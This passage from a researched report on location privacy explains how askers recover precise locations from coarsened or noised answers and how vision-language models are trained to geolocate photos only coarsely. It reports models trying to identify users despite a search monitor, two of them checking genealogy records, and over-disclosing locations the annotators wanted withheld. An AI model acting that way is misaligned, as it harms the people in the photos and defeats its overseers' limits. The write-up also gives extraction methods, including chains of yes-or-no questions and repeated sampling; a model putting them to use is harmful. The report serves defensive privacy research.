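Photos pose the same problem. If a system stores its noise with the wording of a question, it draws new noise when "Where was this taken?" is rephrased as "What place does this picture show?" If it stores the noise with the image file, it draws new noise for every crop. Even a system that recognized crops would draw separate noise for each of five photos taken from one balcony, although all five answers are about the same place.

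A developer could instead tie the noise to the place the model infers. Crops, paraphrases and photos from the same balcony would then all get the same displaced point, as long as the model inferred the same place each time. But that point would be specific to the house, so an asker who suspected a particular house could submit a Street View image of it and check whether the same point came back. Giving many neighbouring places the same reply would prevent this, which amounts to using a region.

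### Regions and their edges

A region fixed in advance has no randomness that an asker could average away by repeating the question. But an asker who can move the region's edge can use it to narrow down the true value. The best evidence comes from dating apps, which tell users roughly how far away other people are.

*How Tinder keeps your exact location (a bit) private* (Heaton, 2018) describes how Tinder made the location data it shared coarser in stages. In 2013, researchers found that Tinder's servers were sending users' exact coordinates to other users' phones. Tinder switched to sending only distances, but with 15 decimal places. An attacker could report three false positions, get the distance to the target from each, and draw three circles that crossed within about 30 m of the target, a method called trilateration. Tinder then rounded the distances to whole miles.

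Rounding alone would not have been enough. Heaton imagines an attacker who moves a false position north in small steps while the app keeps replying "8 miles". When the reply changes to "7 miles", the attacker learns that the target is exactly 7.5 miles away, even though every reply is rounded. With exact distances from three such positions, the attacker can again locate the target by trilateration.

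When Heaton tried this on Tinder, the circles didn't meet. Tinder moved the target to the centre of a grid square about a mile wide before calculating the distance. The distance from any given point was therefore the same wherever the target stood in the square, so no series of distance questions could locate the target more precisely than that square.

In *Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues tested 15 popular dating apps in January 2023 and found users' near-exact positions in six.

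| What an attacker could learn from | Apps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precise distances | Grindr | Position to within a square of about 111 m |
| Rounded distances | happn | Near-exact position |
| A filter that shows or hides people within a chosen distance | Badoo, Bumble, Hinge, Hily | Near-exact position |
| Distances from a grid square | Tinder, LOVOO | Grid square of 1 mile or 1 km |
| Distances from a town centre | POF, MeetMe, Tagged, OkCupid, Meetic | Town |

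Dhondt and colleagues couldn't test the other two apps, Tantan and Jaumo. Hinge and Hily didn't display distances, but their filters still revealed users' positions, because filtering gives a yes-or-no answer to "is this person within 10 km?" based on exact coordinates. The researchers reported the leaks, and the companies made fixes. The apps that had resisted the attack all coarsened users' positions before calculating anything from them.

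Hornet, a gay dating app outside that group of 15, used random noise to obscure users' locations. Hoang, Asano and Yoshikawa had already worked out the noise pattern and located users despite it (*Your Neighbors Are My Spies*, 2016). Bukhteyev found that the app randomly changed the distances it displayed, so he used the order in which it listed people, nearest first, instead (*The Illusion of Privacy*, 2024). He placed a second account at a known distance and checked whether the target was listed before or after it, which let him halve the range of possible distances with each request.

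The app also scrambled the order of people whose distances differed by less than about 50 m. The scrambled order stayed the same while nobody moved, so repeating a request gave no new information, as with stored noise. Bukhteyev moved his own accounts instead and averaged the results. The mean error was 10.9 m with 10 sets of positions, 6.6 m with 25 and 4.5 m with 50. The last two are close to the 6.9 m and 4.9 m that the square-root rule predicts from the first.

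### Sixteen yes-or-no answers

Someone asking about a photo can choose the area that each question covers. "Was this taken within 2 km of Braga cathedral?" works like a dating app's distance filter, which shows whether another user is within a chosen range. A model that follows a rule against naming streets might still answer, because a yes or no is about as coarse as an answer can be.

Suppose the asker knows that the photo was taken within a 625 km² square, 25 km across, and wants to narrow this to a square 100 m across. The larger square contains 62,500 of the smaller ones. A well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining squares, which gives one bit of information. Since log₂ 62,500 is about 15.9, sixteen truthful answers are enough. Eight questions could narrow the east-west position and eight the north-south position, since halving 25 km eight times leaves about 98 m.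 If each question offered four options, eight questions would be enough.

Occasional wrong answers add little protection. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer still gives the asker about 0.53 bits of information, so the asker needs roughly 30 questions instead of 16. This holds only until the questions require more detail than the model can infer. After that, the model is guessing, and further questions add nothing.

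Limiting the detail in each reply therefore doesn't limit what the whole conversation reveals. The questions don't have to look like a search either. A user might ask for the municipality, then the postal district, then the nearest railway station. Each answer narrows the location only to a fairly large area, but the three areas may overlap in only a few streets.

The dating apps' fix also works here. The model, or a program around it, assigns the photo to one cell of a fixed map and answers every question as if the photo came from the centre of that cell. No combination of questions can then distinguish two places in the same cell. But some answers will be false. If a photo was taken 1.9 km from the cathedral and the centre of its cell is 2.1 km away, the model will answer "no" when asked whether the photo was taken within 2 km. The model can stay honest by saying that it is measuring from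 the centre of the district.

Even with this, the fixed edges of the cells can still help reveal a location. If someone posts a series of photos from a walk and the reply changes from one district to the next, the walker crossed the district boundary between those two photos. If the photos were taken a minute apart, both places are close to that boundary, whose position is known.

### Asking a language model again

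A language model normally chooses each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can bring different replies. The randomness isn't planar Laplace noise and has no ε. For a model trained to answer coarsely, the more immediate risk is a slip. If a model says "northern Portugal" 98 times out of 100 and "Braga" twice, the asker has nothing to average and only needs to wait for "Braga". With a probability p of a slip in each independent reply, the chance of at least one slip in n replies is

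1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being more precise than intended, the chance that at least one is too precise is 64% after 50 replies and 87% after 100. A test with one reply per question would give the same model a score of 98%.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how such slips accumulate, though with personal facts rather than locations. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 recorded facts on matters such as health, money and legal trouble. A model received all of a person's facts as its memory of earlier conversations, then did about 46 tasks that involved writing messages on the person's behalf, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled which facts each task needed and which were inappropriate, using prompts with three different attitudes to privacy, and only labels that were the same under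 all three counted. The main measure is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate.

With GPT-5 as the model under test, that share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when Mireshghallah and colleagues ran every prompt five times, because the model revealed different facts in response to identical prompts. Across eight models from 2025 or earlier, the share after five runs ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also passed on the smallest share of the facts that the recipients needed. Prompts that stressed privacy likewise reduced both the leaks and the useful content.

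Nobody in this test was trying to extract anything, so a persistent asker might learn more. The leaks weren't fully independent across runs, though. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each run, five runs would have revealed about 40% of them. The actual figure was 25.1%, which suggests that some facts leaked nearly every time and others almost never. If so, an asker would learn more from the first few repetitions than from later ones.

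The failures often involved too much detail. GPT-5 correctly identified financial information as relevant to a financial aid office, but didn't always leave out unnecessary details. In one message to such an office, a model gave the exact date on which a doctor had increased the person's blood pressure medication, when "a change in my health" would have been more than enough. The scoring doesn't directly reward this kind of coarser wording, because it counts a fact as revealed only if the message states its entire value. A vague mention therefore scores the same as omitting the fact, and partial leaks aren't counted.

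Training can slow the accumulation. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same benchmark with five samples per prompt. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the facts, a model trained with an earlier method about 21%, and one trained with the paper's own method less than 5%. This is a large improvement, but someone using a program could take five hundred samples instead of five. The percentages may not be comparable with those of Mireshghallah and colleagues, because much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the original results hard to reproduce (*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, 2026).

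### Mistakes that do not average away

An asker can also collect many location guesses from a model and combine them. Averaging the coordinates often works poorly. If half the replies name Porto and half name Funchal, on the island of Madeira, the mean lies in the open Atlantic. It is better to count how often each place comes up, since as replies accumulate, the counts show roughly what probability the model assigns to each place.

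But the model may be wrong. Suppose it leans towards Porto for a photo that shows Braga, and names Porto in 60% of replies and Braga in 30%. A thousand more replies will make those percentages more exact without moving Braga into first place. The square-root rule applies only to errors that differ independently from one answer to the next. If all the answers also share an error of size b, and the random part of one answer has a typical size of σ, the root-mean-square error of their mean is

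√(b² + σ²/n).

If all answers share an error of 5 km and each also has a random error of 12 km, a single answer is typically 13 km off, and the mean of a hundred is 5.1 km off. More answers can't reduce the error below 5 km. Hornet had a similar limit after its developers changed the app. Bukhteyev could still locate a user to within about 50 m, but extra measurements no longer improved the result.

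Repeated questions can therefore remove blur that a developer added at random and reveal the model's own best guess. If that guess is wrong, the error gives the people in the photo some protection, but a developer can't promise that protection, and a better model may remove it. The asker can't rely on agreement between replies either, because a hundred matching replies may all be wrong. If Gemini put The Paper's Los Angeles street in Japan because it misread the scene, asking again would probably have produced the same answer.

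Whether an asker can correct a shared error depends on its cause. If a system always moves its answers 3 km to the north-east, an asker can measure the offset by submitting photos of known places and then subtract it. If one misleading roof or road sign caused the error, tests on photos of other places won't reveal it. A second photo of the same street, taken in the other direction, might reveal it because it gives the model different clues.

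## What outside information recovers

A second photo of the street is one example of auxiliary data. Other examples are less obvious, and each may reveal very little on its own. Together, an employer's name and a remark about the walk to work can narrow a city down to a handful of streets.

Suppose a photo shows the view from someone's home, and the asker knows the person lives in Lisbon, Porto or Braga. In this invented example, the three cities together have 10,000 residential streets, 1,500 of them in Braga. The person's professional profile lists an employer with one office in each city, and an old post mentions a ten-minute walk to work. Sixty streets are about ten minutes' walk from one of the offices: 30 in Lisbon, 22 in Porto and 8 in Braga.

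Someone who now lives elsewhere could have written the same post, for example before moving house. Suppose a resident of one of the sixty streets is 1,000 times as likely to have written it as a resident of any other street. By Bayes' rule, the asker gives each of the sixty streets a weight of 1,000 and every other street a weight of 1, removes the streets that the model's reply rules out, and divides each remaining weight by the total of those that remain.

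| What the asker uses | Most likely streets | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| The reply "Braga" | 1,500 | 0.07% |
| The employer and the walk | 60 | 1.4% |
| All three | 8 | 10.5% |

The eight streets have a combined probability of 84%, and the asker can use Street View to compare them with the photo in a few minutes.

The reply "Braga" didn't reveal the street, because the model would have given the same reply for every street in Braga. The street-level detail came from the profile and the post, and the asker learned from the reply only which office mattered. Even if the model had said "Portugal", each of the sixty streets would have stayed at 1.4%, because no reply can remove information the asker already has.

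The calculation assumes that the clues are independent once the street is known. If the profile and the post both date from a previous job, they contain the same error, and the asker may become very confident about the wrong eight streets.

### A few places and times

Phone records give an idea of how little an asker needs to know to identify someone. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people. The records contained no names and gave each time to the hour and each place by the nearest antenna. For 95% of people, no one else's record contained the same four randomly chosen points, each a place and an hour. Making the data coarser reduced this share slowly, roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser lowered it by about a fifth.

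Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of records for a million people and found that three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. They were testing critics' claim that a dataset covering a whole country would hide people better. One critic had estimated that four points would single out only 1% of about 20 million people. Applied to a sample of 200,000 from the same records, that critic's method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, when the real figure was about 70%. Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, though they could prove only a minimum of 22%.

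The share of people singled out also depends on how much they use their phones. In Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users, and more points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

An asker who singles out a record still has to match it to something that includes a name, such as signed restaurant reviews, to learn whose it is. A model's replies can supply the locations needed to single out a record. If the model names the district for each of four dated photos from an anonymous account, its answers are roughly as precise as the phone records, which have a resolution of about a square kilometre. An asker with access to such records could then find the matching one and see the person's other movements. City-level replies are much safer for someone who never leaves the city, because all four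 would name the same place, but they offer less protection to a frequent traveller.

Outside information can even restore what a publisher has removed completely. A Japanese dataset of 100,000 people's movements, YJMob100K, gave positions on an unnamed grid and numbered the days from 0 to 74. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered both the city and the dates:

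1. They compared where people gathered on the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every flip and quarter turn. Nagoya fitted best.
2. They used daily activity to separate working days from days off, which revealed the weekends.
3. Five other days off remained, one of them a Tuesday. Between 2015 and 2024, only one stretch of the Japanese holiday calendar fitted, and it began on 15 September 2019.
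4. As a check, the day with the least activity in residential areas fell on 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan.

When each point consisted of a grid cell and a half-hour period, two points were enough to single out about 97% of people. The grid cells of a person's home and workplace, without any times, were enough to single out about 68%.

### When one answer limits the next

Where someone is at noon limits where they can be at 12:10. *Protecting Locations with Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (Xiao and Xiong, 2014) gives the example of someone who walks from school to a cafeteria while an app reports three blurred positions. Each report alone hides the exact position well enough, but an asker who has a road map or knows the person's habits can combine the three and conclude that the person is in the cafeteria.

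The asker alternates between predicting the next position, from the current belief and the usual movements between places, and applying Bayes' rule to the new report. Suppose the asker thinks there is a 60% chance that a student was at school at noon and a 40% chance that the student was in the library. From school, 70% of students go to the cafeteria and 30% to the gym. From the library, 10% go to the cafeteria and 90% go home. Before the next report, the asker therefore gives the cafeteria a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%.

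If the report is then four times as likely from the cafeteria as from the gym or home, the asker's probability for the cafeteria rises to 77%. The probability for the school at noon also rises, from 60% to 78%, because students in the cafeteria have usually come from there. A developer who blurs each answer separately may overlook that a later answer can make an earlier one more revealing, even if the earlier one seemed safe when the model gave it.

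Ages change more predictably than positions. Suppose a service knows a user's date of birth but reports only an age band, such as 18–24 or 25–34. An asker who checks every day sees the band change on 12 March and learns that the user turned 25 that day, which gives the full date of birth even though each band covers at least seven years.

A model that has a user's birthday from an earlier conversation could switch age bands on the exact day, which would reveal the birthday. A model that estimates age from writing style would reveal the date less precisely, because its replies would probably alternate between the bands for months. Reporting a range of birth years, such as 2000 to 2004, avoids the problem because the range never changes. Moving everyone to their new band on 1 January would reveal the year of birth but not the day.

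To protect the location of a person who is moving, Xiao and Xiong propose that the program track what an asker could already infer. It ranks the possible places by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. If six places have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5%, 3% and 2%, and δ is 0.1, the program keeps the top three. It then adds noise designed to make these three hard to tell apart. If the person is somewhere else, the program treats the nearest of the three as the true place. This avoids using noise to hide the person among places the asker has already ruled out, but it requires a good model of the person's movements. An asker who knows more than the program assumes can rule out more places.

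### What geo-indistinguishability still guarantees

Geo-indistinguishability survives these correlations, but in a weaker form than a user might expect. Andrés and colleagues extended it from single positions to whole traces. With fresh planar Laplace noise for each position, the probabilities of the reports multiply, as they do for repeated answers about one place. For any two paths x₁, …, xₙ and x′₁, …, x′ₙ,

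P(all reports if x) ≤ e^(ε·(d(x₁, x′₁) + … + d(xₙ, x′ₙ))) × P(all reports if x′).

This holds however strongly the positions depend on one another. Whatever the asker has worked out so far, the latest report by itself can still shift the odds between two possible current positions a distance d apart by at most a factor of e^(εd).

The guarantee doesn't limit what a report about one place reveals about another. Suppose an asker wants to know which of two houses, 50 m apart, belongs to the owner of an anonymous account. With ε at ln 4 per 200 m, a report sent from home can shift the odds by at most a factor of 1.4. But the asker also knows that the resident of one house works at a hospital and the resident of the other works at a warehouse 2 km from the hospital. A report sent during working hours can shift the odds between the two workplaces by a factor of more than a million. That report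 will usually identify the workplace, and therefore the house, without breaking the guarantee.

For someone who never moves, the bound becomes the nε of the averaging attack. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2013), in *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces*, reduce this loss by predicting the next position from earlier reports. If the prediction is close enough to the true position, the program reports the prediction and draws no new noise. The check itself must be noisy, because otherwise a repeated point would reveal that the person had stayed put. On GPS traces from Beijing, the method cut the average error by up to 40%, or slowed the build-up of privacy loss by up to 64%. In one comparison, the error fell from 5 km to 3 km, which is still large for someone looking for a restaurant.

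Mishra and colleagues added planar Laplace noise to the Japanese data, with ε set for a radius of 1 km. Nagoya was still the best match. The noise made people's homes only somewhat harder to find, because people return to the same place night after night. Settings that would have protected people well made the data much less useful.

An asker can also use outside information that doesn't come from a person's own reports. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, point out that differential privacy can't stop anyone from learning a pattern about a population and using it against one member. If an asker knows that most of a factory's workers live in one suburb, they can infer that a particular worker probably lives there, however coarse the model's answers are.

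Another possible remedy is correlated noise. When someone moves smoothly and the noise jumps about, an asker can filter much of it out, but errors that last from one reading to the next are harder to remove. Masood, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Preserving Release of Mobile Sensor Data*, replaced phone readings with forecasts and added noise that varied along with them. On a GPS dataset, this reduced the risk of linking a user's sessions by 70%. But if many people share the same error, someone at a known position can measure it and remove it from everyone's readings.

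### The GPS error that everyone shared

The United States made this mistake with GPS. Until 2000, its military deliberately degraded the signals available to civilians worldwide, under a policy called Selective Availability. It introduced small, unpredictable errors into the satellites' clocks, which made receivers miscalculate their distances from the satellites. Civilian receivers were accurate to within 100 m in 95% of cases, and military receivers, which had keys to remove the errors, to within about 21 m.

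Every receiver listening to a satellite got the same clock error. Engineers used this to correct it, with a method called differential GPS:

1. Put a receiver, the reference station, at a point that surveyors have measured exactly.
2. Calculate how far away each satellite should be, and subtract this from the distance that the signal gives. The difference is the error.
3. Broadcast the errors by radio.
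4. Other receivers in the area subtract them from their own measurements.

The degradation also included false information about the satellites' orbits. The resulting error varied with the receiver's location, so a station's corrections became less accurate farther away, but a wide network of stations could correct for this too.

The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes commercial and government correction services that provided close to 1 m accuracy in most populated parts of the world. Even if the military had not degraded the civilian signal, it would have been accurate only to about 30 m without corrections. Civilian agencies of the same government, including the Coast Guard, were building their own correction networks.

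The Department of Defense argued that an enemy would probably choose the easier, uncorrected signal, and that the military could jam or destroy reference stations. The National Research Council disagreed, because an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a reference station in less than an hour and hide its transmissions. Russia's GLONASS satellites also broadcast an undegraded signal. The council recommended turning the degradation off immediately and jamming signals in war zones instead.

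The policy lasted another five years, until President Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) ended it at midnight on 1 May. Clinton cited a demonstrated ability to deny the signals in one region, and threat assessments in which the expected effects on national security were minimal. In 2007, the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its web page *Selective Availability*.

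If a model shifts every answer by the same offset, an asker can measure the offset with a photo of a known place and correct the other answers, as a GPS reference station does. A harder problem is that the asker can also consult a model that doesn't coarsen its answers, much as GPS users could turn to GLONASS. Suppose a free model suggests one street each in Porto, Braga and Vigo, and a better model replies only "Braga". The asker can use the coarse reply to pick the right street from the free model's list.

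The policy did give a worse position to anyone using an ordinary receiver without corrections. But car navigation needed an accuracy of 5 to 20 m, so it also required paid corrections, and much of the cost fell on people the policy was never meant to stop.

### When AI collects the outside information

In each of these cases, someone had to gather and match the outside information. Anthropic argues that this work has protected people more than secrecy has, because much of the data needed to identify them is already public or cheap to buy. Its September 2026 tests suggest that the work is becoming cheap too.

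In the test on a week of Twitter posts, the median error ranged only from 20.1 km for Claude Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3's was 26.4 km, although it used the search tool for only 57% of users. The models differed more on photos, where the best model's median error was about a tenth of Kimi K3's. Someone who wants to know roughly which metropolitan area a person's posts come from therefore doesn't need a leading model, and a city-level answer about that person's photo may tell them little more.

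The result is less alarming at street level. At least one of six models placed 135 users within a kilometre of home, but that was only 8% of the total, and someone asking all six wouldn't know which to believe. The posts also date from 2010, and Anthropic treated the place each user posted from most often as their home, though it could be an office or a campus.

The test restricted the models' searches. A monitor blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a run of words from a post, and Anthropic expects models with unrestricted search to do better. Models regularly tried to identify users anyway. One user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname, and two models looked it up in surname or genealogy records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family, but their final guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

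Anthropic also tested whether models could tell which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person. It had a model write the posts for 200 tasks, set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The score combined the share of proposed matches between accounts that were correct with the share of real matches found. Mythos Preview scored highest. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the fictional protesters hid their identities better.

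A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst around two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were repetitive and sometimes unnatural, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do on real accounts.

Some evidence comes from real accounts. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents matched profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn pages. The agents found up to 55% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Older methods found almost none of the true matches. A LinkedIn page typically names an employer, one of the two clues that narrowed Braga down to eight streets.

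### Several photos of one person

An account's other photos are auxiliary data too, and the asker often has them already. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested what AI agents can infer from a collection of photos, using 2,510 photos of 251 people, each labelled by human annotators for twelve attributes. The agents compared the photos with one another and were particularly good at inferring abstract traits, such as personality type and a tendency to lead, which a single picture seldom reveals. The personality result is doubtful because the labels use the Myers-Briggs categories, which many psychologists don't consider valid. But the paper also covers age and location. According to *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), other recent studies have found that combining images gives a more detailed profile.

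An asker can combine details from several photos to work out a location. One photo may show the view from a flat, another a paper bag from a neighbourhood bakery, and a third a bus stop with a route number. A model asked about each photo separately could answer "Braga" three times and reveal only the city. But an asker who reads the bakery's name and the route number can look up where the route passes the bakery, then search the nearby streets for the view. If the asker uploads all three photos together, the model can do this matching itself, so a developer would need to set the granularity for the whole collection.

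## How models are trained to answer coarsely

A developer who wants coarse answers needs to decide how much detail each case allows and make the model keep to that limit, whether the model handles one photo or a whole album. For photos, people usually set the limit. Methods for making the model follow it range from adding a paragraph to the prompt to changing the model's internal numbers while it writes.

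### The target

Yang and colleagues built VLM-GeoPrivacy, a set of 1,200 labelled photos, from more than 100,000 images in public geolocation datasets. They used a small vision-language model to select images that showed people, political events, unlawful acts, personal information or private spaces. They then checked the selection by hand and favoured harder cases, such as a little-known landmark or a small street sign in the background.

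The resulting set is mostly photos of people. Bystanders in the background account for 30.8%, and people who happen to be in the foreground for another 30.3%. Only 2.5% show private spaces, indoors or out, so the set provides little information about photos of someone's home.

Annotators answered seven questions about each photo. The first six covered how distinctive the place is, whether the photographer meant to share the location or an activity, whether anyone is visible and with the photographer, and whether the photo contains clues the photographer probably overlooked. For the seventh, annotators chose whether the right answer was to abstain, name a country or city, or give the exact place. Answering the first six made them more consistent on the seventh. The guidelines drew on European data protection law, an international covenant on civil rights and a US law on children's privacy.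 They made abstaining the default for politically sensitive events, unlawful behaviour and children.

Two annotators labelled the same 200 photos to check consistency. Their agreement on the level had a Krippendorff's α of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good for such a subjective question. It shows that trained people apply these guidelines alike, but not that the people in the photos would have chosen the same level.

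When Yang and colleagues simply asked where each photo was taken, the best of 14 models, OpenAI's o3, matched the annotators' level of detail on 49.7% of photos. GPT-5 did slightly worse, and most of its errors were over-disclosures. When the annotators wanted no location given, GPT-5 gave one 83.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 gave one 20.4% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

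Even 49.7% is a modest result. Chen and colleagues, who used 1,198 of the photos, counted 485 labelled for abstention, 240 for a country or city and 473 for the exact place. A model that refused every request would therefore have matched about 40% of the labels, and one that always named the city would have matched only 20%.

All five models that Yang and colleagues examined abstained less often than the annotators wanted when faces were visible. They also gave the exact location too rarely when no face was visible or the photographer had meant to share the place. Making a model more cautious in every case would correct the first error but worsen the second.

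### Moderators and written policies

The earliest method used a second model to check the answering model's replies, without changing the answering model itself. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) built GPTGeoChat, a dataset of 1,000 conversations in which annotators asked GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, where images were taken. They labelled each turn with the granularity of the location it revealed. Other models then moderated the conversations by flagging the point at which each had revealed too much.

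At the level of countries and cities, commercial models with a suitable prompt did about as well as models fine-tuned for the task. For finer details, such as the name of a restaurant or building, fine-tuning on labelled conversations seemed necessary. Those details matter most when the limit is set at the city level, because a restaurant's name usually reveals its street. An administrator chooses the limit in advance. Yang and colleagues think this suits an organization with clear rules better than a public chatbot that receives every kind of photo.

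Writing the rule into the prompt takes less work than training. Chen and colleagues tried this on four open-weight models with between 3 and 11 billion parameters. Their prompt included a policy for when to withhold the location, when to give only the country or city, and when to give an exact public location. Over-disclosure fell and under-disclosure rose on all four models, so the policy mainly made them disclose less, whatever the photo showed. On Llama-3.2-11B, over-disclosure fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but under-disclosure rose from 20.6% to 40.7%, so the model matched the annotators slightly less often than it had without the policy.

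Examples may work better than rules. Yang and colleagues added up to three labelled photos to the prompt, chosen to resemble the new photo in context and sensitivity, and all five models they tested improved. With three examples, GPT-5's over-disclosure rate fell by 24.9%. The method requires a library of photos that people have judged and a reliable way to find similar ones. It is least likely to help with unusual photos, where a model most needs guidance.

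### Fine-tuning on coarse answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more likely. Chen and colleagues used it as one of their comparisons. They had GPT-4o-mini write replies to training photos at the level the annotators had chosen, and kept 605 that were well written and at the right level. They then trained the four models on these replies for five passes, using LoRA, a common technique that keeps the original parameters fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones. Photos that called for a country or city were outnumbered, so the researchers repeated examples to give each level equal weight.

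At the middle level, every example answer named only the country. This is a cautious reading of "country or city", but it trains the model to be vaguer than the label requires. For the Braga photo, a model trained this way would learn to say "Portugal" without mentioning that the place is in the north. That answer would be little use to a journalist checking where in the country a video came from.

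Fine-tuning cut over-disclosure to 13.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and 12.3% on Llama, the lowest rates of any method on those two models. On InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, over-disclosure rose slightly, and the model lost much of its general ability. Its score on a benchmark of questions about everyday pictures fell from 75.6% to 43.9%. The other three models' scores fell by at most about 4 points on any of three benchmarks, and some rose. The policy prompt did more damage to InstructBLIP than fine-tuning did, lowering its score on the everyday-pictures benchmark to 8.6%. A model that weak may be unable to handle a long instruction unrelated to the question.

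Changing the rule requires preparing new examples and retraining the model. A developer who wants one policy for journalists and another for the public may need two fine-tuned versions.

### Steering the hidden states

Chen and colleagues' own method does not change the model's parameters. It builds on their finding that a simple formula can predict the appropriate level of detail from a model's hidden states more accurately than the model's replies reflect it. A router selects a level for each photo, and a second component shifts the hidden states towards that level while the model writes its reply.

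They built the router from 717 labelled photos, in five steps:

1. Give the model a photo and the question, and record the hidden state h at the last token (word or part of a word) of the prompt, before the reply begins.
2. Average these states separately over the photos labelled abstain (A), country or city (B) and exact (C). Call the averages μ_A, μ_B and μ_C.
3. Compute the direction that leads from more detail to less: a = unit(unit(μ_A − μ_B) + unit(μ_B − μ_C)), where "unit" means scaling a vector to length 1.
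4. Score a new photo by how far its state lies along this direction: u = (h − h̄) · a, where h̄ is the average over all 717 photos.
5. Compare the score with two cut-offs. If u is at least τ_AB, choose abstention. If it is below τ_BC, choose the exact place. In between, choose the country or city.

A single direction is enough only if the step from B to A points roughly the same way as the step from C to B. To check this, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the two steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At each model's best layer, the similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.93.

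The second part uses a different set of averages. The model first answers the training photos without any intervention, and GPT-4o-mini judges how precise each reply is. Averaging the hidden states over the words of the replies at each level gives m_A, m_B and m_C, and from these come two steering vectors, v_A = m_A − m_B and v_C = m_C − m_B. While the model answers a new question, a program changes the current hidden state before each new token:

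- abstain: h becomes h + α_A·v_A
- country or city: h stays the same
- exact place: h becomes h + α_C·v_C

The numbers α_A and α_C set the strength of the push, and the researchers tuned them separately for each model on 238 further photos.

The middle line is the method's weak point for producing coarse answers. When the router decides that a photo calls for one, the program does nothing, and the model replies as it would have anyway. The method can push a model towards saying nothing or saying more, but not towards an answer like "a city in northern Portugal". The router may also rarely choose the middle level, since the two cut-offs on Llama were nearly equal, at 2.548 and 2.540.

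The table gives the over-disclosure and then the under-disclosure percentages for the 243 test photos. The fixed push steers every reply towards less detail. In the last row, the steering uses the annotators' level instead of the router's.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.2-11B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.0 / 37.0 | 43.6 / 9.1 | 40.7 / 20.6 | 26.2 / 40.8 |
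| Policy in the prompt | 18.1 / 42.4 | 41.7 / 9.5 | 23.9 / 40.7 | 17.4 / 45.0 |
| Fixed push | 19.0 / 38.0 | 34.7 / 15.3 | 24.7 / 30.9 | 19.2 / 42.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.3 / 29.2 | 13.2 / 22.6 | 12.3 / 27.2 | 28.0 / 23.5 |
| Router and steering | 16.9 / 28.9 | 30.7 / 10.8 | 28.0 / 17.7 | 18.8 / 27.1 |
| Correct level and steering | 12.8 / 14.5 | 25.7 / 0.4 | 24.7 / 9.9 | 7.3 / 21.8 |

Routing and steering reduced both kinds of error on three of the four models. Neither the policy prompt nor the fixed push reduced both on any model. Steering matched the annotators more often than fine-tuning on two models and less often on the other two, but with only 243 photos, a gap of two or three points could be chance. If over-disclosure matters more than unhelpfulness, fine-tuning was clearly better on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. With steering, those two models still revealed a location for more than half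 of the photos where the annotators wanted none.

Steering did little harm to general ability. Across four models and three benchmarks, the loss was under 3 points in 11 of 12 cases. The largest loss was 4.3 points, for InstructBLIP on exam questions. Each benchmark had about 200 questions, so most of these losses represent only a few answers.

The last row of the table matters most for coarsening. Even with the correct level for every photo, the models' replies missed it in 26% to 35% of cases. Better judgement about which photos are sensitive would not have removed these errors, because they arose after the level was set, when the models wrote their replies. On Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all of the errors were over-disclosures. The published rates imply that the model named an exact place for about half of the photos that called for a country or city, which are the photos where the program does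 not intervene.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling the model the router's chosen level in words instead of changing its hidden states. This did worse on three models, but on Qwen3.5-4B, the newest, it matched the annotators on 65.4% of photos, compared with 58.5% for steering and 64.2% for fine-tuning. Evidence from one model is weak, but it suggests that as models get better at following instructions, the difficult part may be choosing the level, and a plain sentence may be enough to tell the model which level to use.

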